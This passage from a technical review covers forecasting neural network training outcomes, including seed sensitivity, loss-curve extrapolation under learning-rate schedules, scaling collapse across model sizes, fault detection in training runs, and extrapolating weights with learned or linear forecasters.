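Kwok and colleagues repeated their experiment with other settings. A wider, shallower network was the most stable. A warmup ten times longer and a batch four times larger also improved stability. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, both made training less stable. Combining the wide network with the long warmup improved stability more than either change alone, but a disturbance at the start still produced a barrier.

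*The Butterfly Effect* does not identify what becomes fixed during the sensitive period. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) offers some evidence from the top singular vectors of the weight matrices, the directions in which each layer acts most strongly. Networks in the same basin had similar top directions. Disturbing these directions long before they had settled raised the final barrier and removed the similarity. The basin may therefore depend on which strong directions form early, although the disturbance could have caused the two changes separately.

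Pretraining generally makes networks much more stable during fine-tuning, but more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million updates of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes made OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may make a model brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

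These experiments branched the training of image classifiers from scratch and the fine-tuning of language models. None branched the pretraining of a large language model, where each extra copy would take as much compute as the rest of the run. The sensitive period could be short there too, but the results for image classifiers are not a reliable guide to its length, because ResNet-50 took 20% of its run to settle and ResNet-20 took only 3%.

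### Different basins, nearly the same loss

A forecaster can predict the final loss without knowing which basin a network will end up in if most of the basins that training reaches are about equally good. The basins were about equally good in Kwok and colleagues' main experiments, where the CIFAR-10 networks all reached 88% to 90% test accuracy, even when large barriers separated them.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect of the seed on a language model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each row:

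| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the final loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources of randomness had added independent variation, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The observed 0.0082 fits the idea that either source alone is enough to send a run to a different basin, after which more randomness makes little difference. But five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, so the difference could be chance.

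A barrier also does not prove that two networks compute different functions, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its position in weight space but not its outputs. *BUMP* (2026) traces the history of the conjecture that barriers between separately trained networks disappear once researchers match up the networks' units. Experiments first supported it for very wide networks with one type of normalization, and later for other networks. For transformers, researchers removed the barriers by allowing a broader class of changes than reordering.

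Kwok and colleagues tried such matching on their disturbed copies, but it didn't lower the barriers. The copies also had different internal representations. In the ResNet experiments, averaging the two copies' outputs improved accuracy more when their representations were less alike. A better matching method might still find a path without a barrier, but the copies seem to have learned somewhat different functions.

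### What varies between seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model that had loss spikes and ended with poor scores. Individual answers varied much more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000. It then fell to about 0.5 by update 10,000 and stayed there until the end, at update 143,000. The early agreement may have come from models choosing the same wrong answers before they had learned much.

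*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After a short initial phase of nearly uniform predictions, the models quickly became more alike, then sharply diverged. They then slowly converged again, with larger models doing so faster, except for small models, which never reconverged. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Forecasts of the text a small model will produce are therefore likely to depend more on the seed than forecasts for a large model.

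Two models with the same accuracy can make very different predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example in which two fine-tuned models are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction only 20% of the time. This is the lowest possible agreement at that accuracy, because the models must be right on the same inputs at least 20% of the time.

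Scores on single benchmarks are also less stable than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed, while a measure based on average loss was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. The average score over many tasks differed by at most 0.5 points, but the score on a grammar test differed by 1.6.

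For some abilities, the seed determines whether the model learns them at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which the scores of different seeds form two separate groups. The average score may not match any run, so a forecaster would do better to give a probability of success. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested when the Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million weights, but some smaller models never did. Successful runs learned the task at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

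To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, which could not. These patterns determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and inserting them recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed, and when the model became able to do the task depended on when the right attention patterns formed.

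*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work that found traces of the training seed in the final weights of language models.

### Mapping the paths that runs take

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for differences in how training runs proceeded as well as in their results. They described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts the checkpoints into a few states and estimates how likely a run is to move from one state to another.

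One experiment used 40 small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, a task that produces grokking. Two runs went directly from the initial state to the generalizing state, taking 1,810 epochs on average. Another 34 first entered an intermediate state and took 2,950, while the remaining four first entered a different state and took 5,450. The overall size of the weights fell moderately at the start of the direct route, and by less or more on the others. Only two runs took the direct route, so this is weak evidence that the early drop in weight size can serve as a warning sign.

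By contrast, 40 runs of an image classifier all followed the same sequence of states. When Hu and colleagues removed its normalization layers and the shortcut connections between layers, the runs followed either a fast path or a slow one, which took an average of 3,530 and 7,260 updates respectively. Adding normalization and other stabilizing changes to the networks that grokked made them less sensitive to the seed. The variation therefore came largely from the design of the network and its training, so a developer can reduce it.

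Hu and colleagues related convergence times to the states of completed runs, so they say they were not forecasting. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to forecast outcomes for the Pythia models. The time each run spent in each of five states explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten largest models, and the two failed runs had left the normal sequence of states long before their scores dropped. But the same method explained only 3% of the variation among the models with 160 million weights, none of which had failed. A formula based on five counts can also fit ten runs well by chance. To predict reliably from only the early part of each run, Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates. Stopping a bad run at that point would save at most 16% of its updates.

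### Lyapunov exponents as predictors

In *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024) tested whether a run's sensitivity to disturbances predicts its final loss. They used a network with only six weights and three biases, so they could calculate a Lyapunov exponent for each of nine directions. They trained it 8,000 times on a simple regression task with standard initial weights. Half the runs used ReLU units and half used tanh units. Some ReLU runs got stuck at a loss above 100, while the best runs ended below 4.

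A run could have a positive exponent and still not fail. The largest exponent was positive in 33% of the ReLU runs and 62% of the tanh runs, yet no tanh run ended with a loss above 100. The ReLU runs that failed had at least three positive exponents, and their other exponents were near or above zero.

They then used exponents measured early in training to predict which ReLU runs would fail. The table gives the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

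| Epoch, out of 23,467 | Best single exponent | All nine exponents combined | Current loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| 640 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.972 |
| 1,280 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.972 |
| 1,920 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The exponents contained information about the outcome, but the current loss also predicted it very well. At the earliest point, the loss did slightly better than all nine exponents combined. The best single exponent did better still, but a forecaster would need to know in advance which one to use. Sharafi and colleagues doubt that the gain justifies the extra computation.

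The amount of computation would be a much bigger problem for a large network, because the calculation uses a matrix that describes how each weight affects the change in every other weight. Nine parameters give 81 entries, but a million would give a trillion. A practical method would have to estimate a few exponents without building the whole matrix, and researchers would then have to show that those exponents predict something that the loss does not.

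### The border between trainable and untrainable settings

Training can also be sensitive to its settings. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a network with 16 hidden units many times from the same initial weights, varying the learning rates of its two layers. On a map of these learning rates, the border between those where training converged and those where it diverged was intricate, and new detail kept appearing as the map was magnified more than ten billion times.

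The border was fractal in all six conditions tested, including training with minibatches, training on a single example, and even training a deep linear network.

The border's fractal dimension determines how much knowing the settings more precisely improves a forecast. For a border of dimension D on a two-dimensional map, the share of settings within a distance r of the border is roughly proportional to r^(2 − D) when r is small. These are the settings whose outcome is uncertain if the learning rates are known only to within r. A smooth curve has dimension 1, so knowing the learning rates ten times more precisely reduces the uncertain share to a tenth. With a dimension of 1.98, near the top of the measured range, the same improvement reduces it by only about 5%.

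Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, found similar borders for a transformer with 95,973 weights, trained with Adam to predict characters in Shakespeare. The borders' estimated dimensions ranged from 1.54 to 1.98. Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its late losses averaged below 0.4 and it met two other conditions. Part of the border may therefore separate good runs from mediocre ones, rather than stable runs from ones that diverged.

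A fractal border can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a cosine ripple to simple loss functions. The border became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, meaning it no longer had the shape of a single bowl.

Sohl-Dickstein chose which regions to map by hand and notes that some parts of the border are not fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the last layer trains, and a simple formula describes how it changes. Far from the border, a small change in the settings does not affect whether training succeeds. But the best learning rates are often close to those that make training unstable, so developers who want fast training may choose settings where success is hardest to predict.

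## Extrapolating loss curves

Perturbing a single weight in the first few updates can change a run's final weights, but its loss usually follows much the same path whatever the seed. A forecaster can therefore estimate the rest of the loss curve from its first part, without predicting the weights. The main difficulty is knowing what shape the rest of the curve should have.

### Shapes learned from other curves

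Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) forecast learning curves with a weighted sum of eleven formulas for curves that level off. Their method uses random sampling to find many versions of this sum that fit the early part of a curve, then extends each one. The spread of the extended curves indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The researchers used these forecasts to stop runs that were unlikely to beat the best earlier run.

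Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimization (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) forecasts many training runs together. It assumes that each loss curve decays roughly exponentially toward a final value, and that runs with similar settings reach similar values. A search can then pause ("freeze") a run and resume ("thaw") it if its forecast later looks better than the alternatives.

Domhan and colleagues' sampling is slow because it has to start again for every prefix. LC-PFN, which Adriaensen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by using a transformer trained in advance. They generated 10 million artificial curves, hid the end of each one, and trained the transformer to assign probabilities to the hidden values. Given a real prefix, it produces a forecast in one pass, more than 10,000 times faster than the sampling. Because the transformer learned from the artificial curves, it gives little probability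 to shapes that are rare among them.

All three methods expect a curve to go on flattening smoothly. A planned change in the learning rate can upset that expectation.

### Allowing for the learning rate schedule

While the learning rate is constant, a language model's loss often roughly follows a power law, L₀ + At^(−α), where t is the number of updates, L₀ is the value the loss approaches, and α determines how quickly it approaches that value. A simple forecast fits L₀, A and α to the early part of training and extends the curve. This forecast doesn't account for the drop in loss that occurs when the learning rate decays and the noise in the weights shrinks.

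Tissue and colleagues (2024) added a term for this drop:

L = L₀ + A S₁^(−α) − C S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all updates so far, which measures progress better than the number of updates does. S₂ collects the benefit of every reduction in the rate:

S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) ρ^(i − k)

where i runs over all updates so far, k runs from 1 to i, and ρ is slightly less than 1. A reduction of size Δ adds Δ to S₂ immediately, ρΔ at the next update, ρ²Δ at the one after, and so on, up to a total of Δ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.999, most of the benefit arrives over the next few thousand updates.

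Suppose a run lasts 40,000 updates. The learning rate stays at 0.001 for the first 32,000 and then falls linearly to zero. Let L₀ = 2.1, A = 1.5, α = 0.5, C = 0.1 and ρ = 0.999. At the end of the plateau, S₁ is 32 and the loss is 2.365. If the learning rate stayed constant, S₁ would reach 40, so a power law fitted to the plateau gives a forecast of 2.337 for the final loss. With the decay, S₁ reaches only 36, which makes the loss slightly higher, but S₂ reaches 0.875, which lowers it by 0.0875. The final loss is 2.2625. The power-law forecast therefore has a skill of only 0.27, even though the forecaster saw 80% of the run and fitted the plateau exactly.

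A forecaster can't estimate C or ρ from a plateau, because the learning rate hasn't yet fallen, and must instead get them from an earlier run that included a decay. Tissue and colleagues reported that one or two complete curves were enough to fit their law and predict the loss under other schedules. When the decay is slow, each reduction has time to take full effect, and the final loss is a linear function of the final learning rate. Liu and colleagues found the same relationship in GPT-2, except at very low final rates.

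Luo and colleagues (2025) let the benefit of each reduction arrive along a power law instead of an exponential:

L = L₀ + A S₁^(−α) − B Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) G(ηₖ^(−γ) Sₖ)

G(x) = 1 − (1 + Cx)^(−β)

Sₖ is the sum of the learning rates since update k. G starts at zero and rises toward 1 as the weights settle after the reduction. How quickly they settle depends on the learning rates after the reduction, whereas in the law of Tissue and colleagues settling always takes the same number of updates. Luo and colleagues also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, and that schedule beat the widely used cosine schedule in real runs. This is a demanding test because the search tends to favour schedules whose final loss the law underestimates.

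### One curve for every size

Both laws have several constants to fit. A forecaster who has already trained smaller models can use those models' loss curves as a template instead of choosing a formula. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work very precisely.

They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict either the next piece of a computer-generated image or the next move in a chess game. They also trained seven-layer networks on an artificial regression problem. Each model trained for its compute-optimal length, the number of training tokens that gives the lowest loss for the compute used. Larger models therefore trained for longer and reached lower losses, so the raw loss curves did not line up.

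To compare them, Qiu and colleagues rescaled both axes. They replaced the number of tokens with the fraction x of the run completed, and the loss L(x) with

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

L₀ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The rest is the reducible loss, and ℓ is the current reducible loss divided by its final value, so every rescaled curve ends at 1. Surprisingly, the curves for different model sizes also matched earlier in training, which Qiu and colleagues call scaling collapse.

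Suppose that in small runs, the reducible loss at 20% of training is 1.3 times its final value. If a large run with the same recipe has a reducible loss of 0.65 at that point, its final reducible loss should be near 0.65/1.3 = 0.50. With an irreducible loss of 1.8, the total loss should then fall from 2.45 at 20% of training to about 2.30 at the end.

A small error in L₀ barely changes the forecast, but a large one matters. Suppose the loss of one small run was 2.84 at 20% of training and 2.60 at the end. Setting L₀ to 1.7 instead of 1.8 changes that run's ratio from 1.30 to 1.27 and the forecast for the large run from 2.30 to 2.29. Setting L₀ to zero lowers the forecast to 2.24. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the curves did not collapse when L₀ was far from the estimated irreducible loss.

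### Why the curves coincide

With a constant learning rate, the measured curves were close to a sum of two power laws:

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is now the number of training tokens, p is the number of weights, and the units absorb any constant multipliers. The first power law shrinks with more training and the second with a larger model. Compute is proportional to t × p, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The loss is lowest when a 1% change in either would have the same effect, which requires

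μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν)

At the end of a compute-optimal run, the training term is therefore always r = ν/μ times the size term. Earlier in the run, at fraction x, the training term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ), while the size term is the same. Dividing by the final reducible loss gives

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

Model size cancels out. With μ = ν = 0.3, for example, ℓ is 1.31 at 20% of training for a model of any size. If larger models train for too long or too briefly, the ratio between the two terms changes with size and the curves separate.

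Collapse of the loss curves is a sensitive check on how a developer scales up models. For the chess models, the best training length grew as the number of weights to the power 1.02. Raising this exponent to 1.2 made the final losses only slightly worse but clearly separated the curves. In the regression networks, using the same learning rate at every width instead of following μP also separated the curves, even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly identical.

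### Splitting the loss into two parts

A sum of power laws does not fit the curves under most learning rate schedules, yet they still collapse. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues divided the loss into a noiseless part and a noise part:

L(τ) ≈ F(τ) + ¼ η(τ) V(τ)

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates so far, F is the loss that training without gradient noise would give, and V is the variance of the gradient noise after the optimizer's rescaling, summed over all the weights. The schedule affects the noise term directly through η, but affects F only through τ. The noise term is the ησ²/4 of Liu and colleagues' valley model, summed over all directions. The approximation assumes that the learning rate and the noise change slowly enough for the weights to keep settling.

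If two runs of the same model have different schedules, F is the same wherever their values of τ match. A forecaster can therefore start from the curve of a run with a constant rate η and correct only the noise part. For a new schedule with rate η′ and noise variance V′, the predicted loss is

L′(τ) ≈ L(τ) + a(η′ − η)V′(τ)

The theory suggests that a should be about 0.25. On the image task, Qiu and colleagues found that a single value of 0.21 gave predictions close to the measured curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. They left out a smaller term for the change in the noise variance. Including it sometimes made the fit worse, which they could not explain.

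The good fit supports the theory, but V′ comes from the run whose loss the formula predicts, so a forecaster would not have it in advance. A second regularity helps with this. For a given schedule, the ratio of V to the reducible loss depended almost entirely on the fraction of training completed and hardly at all on the model's size. A forecaster could measure this ratio, h, on a small run and use it for a large one. The reducible loss under the constant rate is then divided by

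1 − ah(η′ − η)

Suppose a constant-rate run has a reducible loss of 0.50, and ah is 0.25 with the peak learning rate scaled to 1. Lowering the rate from 1 to 0 divides the reducible loss by 1.25, reducing it to 0.40. The divisor is the same for models of every size, so the curves still coincide after the schedule changes their shape.

### Closer than the noise between seeds

When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled loss curves of models of different sizes matched each other more closely than the unscaled curves of one model trained with different random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It held for up to the last half of training and did not occur with a constant learning rate.

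The explanation lies in dividing each run by its own final loss. A run that has been slightly unlucky by 80% of training will usually still be slightly unlucky at the end, so most of the bad luck cancels. Only the noise that enters between the two points remains, and a low learning rate lets in little. According to the noise model, the remaining spread should be proportional to

√(η(1 − τ/τ_end))

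where τ_end is the value of τ at the end of the run. The measured spread followed this closely across many schedules.

Dividing a run's current reducible loss by ℓ(x) gives a forecast with a relative error of about the size of this spread. Because the forecast accounts for the random noise that has already affected the run, it can be more accurate than any forecast from the settings alone. But it becomes this precise only late in training. At 20% of training, most of the noise that will make seeds differ may be still to come.

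### Collapse in families of language models

Qiu and colleagues worked with small models and mainly varied their width. Developers of language models also change depth, batch size and weight decay as they scale up. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling with Collapse* that the loss curves of such models still coincide if the models have the same learning rate schedule, number of training tokens per weight, and optimizer timescale.

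The timescale describes how long past updates affect the weights under AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. Weight decay gradually shrinks the effect of old updates, so with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the weights are roughly an average over the last 1/(ηλ) updates. If η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, that is 10,000 updates, or 20% of a run of 50,000. With a short timescale, the effect of the initial weights fades quickly, but less of the gradient noise is averaged out. The loss then falls faster at the beginning but levels off higher if the learning rate is constant.

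Bergsma and colleagues divided the training loss by its final value, without subtracting an irreducible loss, because this aligned their curves best. The rescaled curves were similar for models with 111 million to 3.3 billion weights, all trained on 20 tokens per weight with roughly the same timescale. The largest model took about 1,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest. The curves of Meta's Llama-2 models, which differ in both tokens per weight and timescale, do not coincide.

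They then trained a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights, on 20, 80 or 234 tokens per weight. The curves coincided closely at 80 tokens per weight. At 20, they differed slightly at the start, probably because the warmup took up different fractions of the runs. At 234, the larger models' training losses fell below the common curve late in the run, but their losses on held-out text matched the forecast, so the training loss alone would have overstated their progress.

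### Finding a fault

To compare an unfinished run with the common curve, a developer has to divide its loss by a final loss that isn't yet known. Bergsma and colleagues considered extrapolating the final loss from smaller models, but instead chose the value that best aligned the run with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. After that, any growing gap between the two curves suggests a problem.

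This comparison helped diagnose a training problem in the Celerity model with 1.8 billion weights. The model's training loss rose suddenly after 90% of the run, and even that rise was hard to see without smoothing. Comparison with the curve of the model with 500 million weights showed that the run had begun to go wrong at about 60%. The timing ruled out repetitive data near the end as the cause and pointed to a job restart on a different allocation of machines. The team then tested different batch sizes against the reference curve and traced the problem to a numerical error in the loss code, which occurred only when the machines processed certain numbers of examples at once. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the 60% point, the new run followed the reference closely.

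Monitoring the gap throughout would have given a warning earlier than the visible rise did, by about 30% of the run. It would be less useful for a fault in the first quarter, because the alignment needs a fault-free stretch of the run. A gap also shows only that the run differs from the smaller one. The late divergence at 234 tokens per weight produced a gap even though the code was working.

### Choosing settings from unfinished runs

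Developers often try several settings, stop all the runs early and keep the one with the lowest loss so far. This can pick the wrong setting if the loss curves cross later. Bergsma and colleagues showed that the curves cross in a typical comparison of batch sizes with fixed weight decay, because changing the batch size also changes the timescale. When they adjusted the weight decay to keep the timescale fixed, the order of the curves hardly changed, and stopping at 25% of training was enough to find the best batch size.

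Sometimes the timescale has to vary, for example when weight decay is the setting under study. The forecaster then needs a different reference curve for each candidate. Training a small model for each would work, but Bergsma and colleagues also fitted a formula that supplies the curves:

ℓ(x) ∝ x^(−0.05) + b η(x)^q

scaled so that ℓ(1) = 1, with small constants added to prevent extreme values at either end. The first term describes steady progress and the second the effect of the schedule. They let b depend on the timescale and q on the number of tokens per weight, each through a power law. Compared with fixed values of b and q, this reduced the average error by two thirds, though the error was still about twice as large as when they fitted both constants to each curve separately. The constants came from models with 111 million weights, and the predictions became more accurate for larger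 models.

To choose a setting, they aligned each partial run with its predicted curve, read off the implied final loss and picked the setting with the lowest. In a comparison of weight decays for a model with 1.7 billion weights, this method found a setting almost as good as the best one after 30% of training. At 3.3 billion weights, 10% was enough. Picking the run with the lowest current loss also worked early in training for the larger model, but it failed for the smaller one. Choosing the best setting is easier than forecasting its loss, because an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their order.

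### Predictors that use more than the loss

A network's gradients and weights might indicate how training will turn out earlier than its loss does. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* tested this on its 23,788 short runs. Each run trained one of three networks (ResNet-18, a small convolutional network or a simple two-layer network) on one of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, for at most 15 epochs. The learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalization varied between runs.

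Besides training loss and accuracy, the researchers recorded how consistent the gradient's direction was from one minibatch to the next and how much the overall size of the weights had grown since initialization. Once, near the start, they also recorded the share of inactive units in the next-to-last layer. They gave these signals and the four settings to gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each forecast used only the run's own record, not those of other runs in progress.

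After five epochs, a third of the full run, the trees explained 92% to 99% of the variance in final test accuracy, depending on the network and dataset. They also predicted whether a run would finish in the better half of its group. Given one random run from each half, they ranked the pair correctly 98.3% to 99.8% of the time. A third task was to predict failure, defined as a loss that diverged or a final accuracy below a fixed threshold, such as 45% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

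Predictions that explain most of the variance can still have sizeable errors when outcomes vary widely. If final accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, explaining 92% to 99% of the variance leaves a typical error of 2 to 6 points. Such predictions are accurate enough to identify a hopeless run but often not to choose between two good ones.

The result may also not carry over to other searches, because many of the runs were near the border between success and failure. After a first round with widely varying settings, the researchers estimated which settings were likely to fail and placed about half of the second round near that border, to keep the task from being trivial. An ordinary search might contain more runs that clearly succeed or fail, which are easy to tell apart. A search among settings already known to be sensible might contain only similar runs, and the same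 predictors could then explain much less of the variance.

In a separate comparison without the four settings, the gradient and weight signals improved on forecasts made from loss and accuracy for every network and dataset. The gain ranged from negligible to substantial, so recording the extra signals will not always be worth the effort.

### Forecasts and their recipes

The telemetry predictors usually transferred well between similar networks trained on the same images. On a different image collection, they still ranked runs fairly well but often got the accuracies wrong, because an accuracy that is normal for one collection is high or low for the other. Switching from a convolutional network to the simple two-layer network on CIFAR-10 hurt the ranking more than changing the image collection did.

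The other methods have the same weakness. Tissue and colleagues' constants describe a particular model, dataset and optimizer. Qiu and colleagues' common curve applies to models scaled up in a particular way, and Bergsma and colleagues had to match three controls to make the curves of language models coincide. A forecaster can detect some of these differences from the prefix, but not a change that the developer makes later. The developer knows about planned changes within a run, but a forecast across several generations of models also has to allow for future inventions.

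Changes to the training recipe can greatly improve compute efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest budget they tested, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better models and training methods improved it 3.7-fold. They judged the models by benchmark scores because loss on one fixed dataset isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

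### The bend of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. It gives them as log-perplexity, which is the usual average loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model, corresponding to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

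*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of these models by release date. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. From February to November, the first line would have fallen by about 0.017 if extended, while the second falls by 0.117. Each point came from a different recipe, and the developer was free to change the next one, although four years of data may have made the earlier trend look dependable.

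Cotra and Denain placed the bend after seeing the data, and some of it could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the OpenAI post, thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. If it splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress before 2026, but the new tokenizer came too early to produce the steep fall afterwards. In the commentary, thezvi also notes that OpenAI had little held-out data, but doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

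The content of the test set matters too. Raschka suggests that some gains in pretraining may come from choosing how much code to include in the training data. More code would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase more than the loss on ordinary prose, so the size of the bend may be specific to code.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum reply to METR, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply all the research accumulated in that time at once and use compute that it had been unable to exploit. gw treats this as the default explanation that any alternative has to beat, but does not claim that it is definitely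 true.

On that account, the law relating loss to compute could have held all along. A loss curve that follows a power law in compute will bend when plotted against time if the developer suddenly uses more compute, and better methods can shift the whole curve down. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to separate these two effects. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve, also plotted over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

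## Extrapolating the weights themselves

If a forecast of a network's weights is good enough, a developer can load the predicted weights and skip the updates in between. A forecast of the loss only indicates how the run is likely to end. Most research on weight forecasting aims to skip updates, so it usually reports the training time saved rather than the accuracy of the forecast.

### Forecasting each weight from its own past

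In *Introspection*, Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) noticed that most weights in small image classifiers barely moved during training, and that the few that moved a lot tended to keep rising or keep falling. To use this pattern, they trained a small forecasting network with one hidden layer of 40 units. It takes the values of one weight at updates 0, 0.4t, 0.7t and t, and estimates the same weight at update 2t. They trained it on about 800,000 weight histories, all from a single classifier of handwritten digits.

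They then applied the forecaster to other networks, replacing every weight with its predicted value at a few chosen updates and then resuming ordinary training. A CIFAR-10 classifier normally needed 40,000 updates to reach 85.7% accuracy. With two or three of these replacements between updates 12,000 and 20,000, it needed about 28,000. The forecaster also sped up the training of a recurrent network, though it had learned from a different type of unit.

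Exact forecasts would have saved much more training. One of the CIFAR-10 runs jumped at updates 12,000 and 17,000. An exact first jump would have moved the network to its state at update 24,000, and an exact second jump would have skipped another 17,000 updates, taking it immediately past update 40,000. Instead, it needed about 11,000 more updates. Accuracy also dropped briefly after some jumps. Sinha and colleagues attribute these drops to the forecaster treating each weight separately, which leaves weights that work together mismatched until further training realigns them.

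### Learned forecasters with more information

The Weight Nowcaster Network (Jang et al., 2023) forecasts a weight's value five epochs ahead from its history over the last five epochs, including the changes from one epoch to the next. It still treats each weight separately. NiNo, a later method from Knyazev and colleagues, treats the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the links between them. Information passes along the links, so the forecast for one weight can depend on the weights around it. *Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) cites a speed-up of up to 50% for NiNo.

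Shou, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tried to forecast much further ahead with a simpler forecaster, LFD-2, which makes a linear forecast from only the first and latest weights. They tested it on regression problems with three weights and a single minimum, where the correct weights had a standard deviation of 1. After LFD-2 saw the first 20 updates of full-batch gradient descent, its typical error grew from 0.005 at 20 updates ahead to 0.09 at 180 updates ahead. A version that saw only the latest weights had an error of 0.68 at the longer horizon, presumably because one point doesn't show which way the weights are moving. With minibatch noise, LFD-2's errors at the two horizons rose to 0.03 and 0.17.

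All these forecasters have to learn from earlier training. *Predictive Differential Training Guided by Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the performance of a forecaster trained on a library of checkpoints depends on how closely the new run resembles the runs that produced them.

### A linear map applied repeatedly

Koopman methods need only the current run. According to Koopman theory, a linear rule can describe a nonlinear system if it tracks enough functions of the system's state, possibly infinitely many. In practice, researchers usually track the weights alone and fit a linear map from each snapshot to the next:

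wᵢ₊₁ ≈ A wᵢ

Let the columns of W be all the snapshots except the last, and the columns of W′ all except the first. The least-squares fit is

A = W′W⁺

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, a substitute for the inverse that every matrix has. Applying A τ times to the latest snapshot gives a forecast τ steps ahead.

With a single weight, A is just a number. Suppose three snapshots of the weight are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.70. Then

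A = (1.00 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.70) / (1.00² + 0.80²) = 1.36 / 1.64 ≈ 0.829

and the forecast five steps ahead is 0.70 × 0.829⁵, or about 0.27. But the weight may really be settling at 0.60, since its distance from 0.60 has halved at each step, from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.10. In that case, its true value five steps ahead is 0.603. The forecast is far too low because repeated multiplication by a number below 1 always leads to zero.

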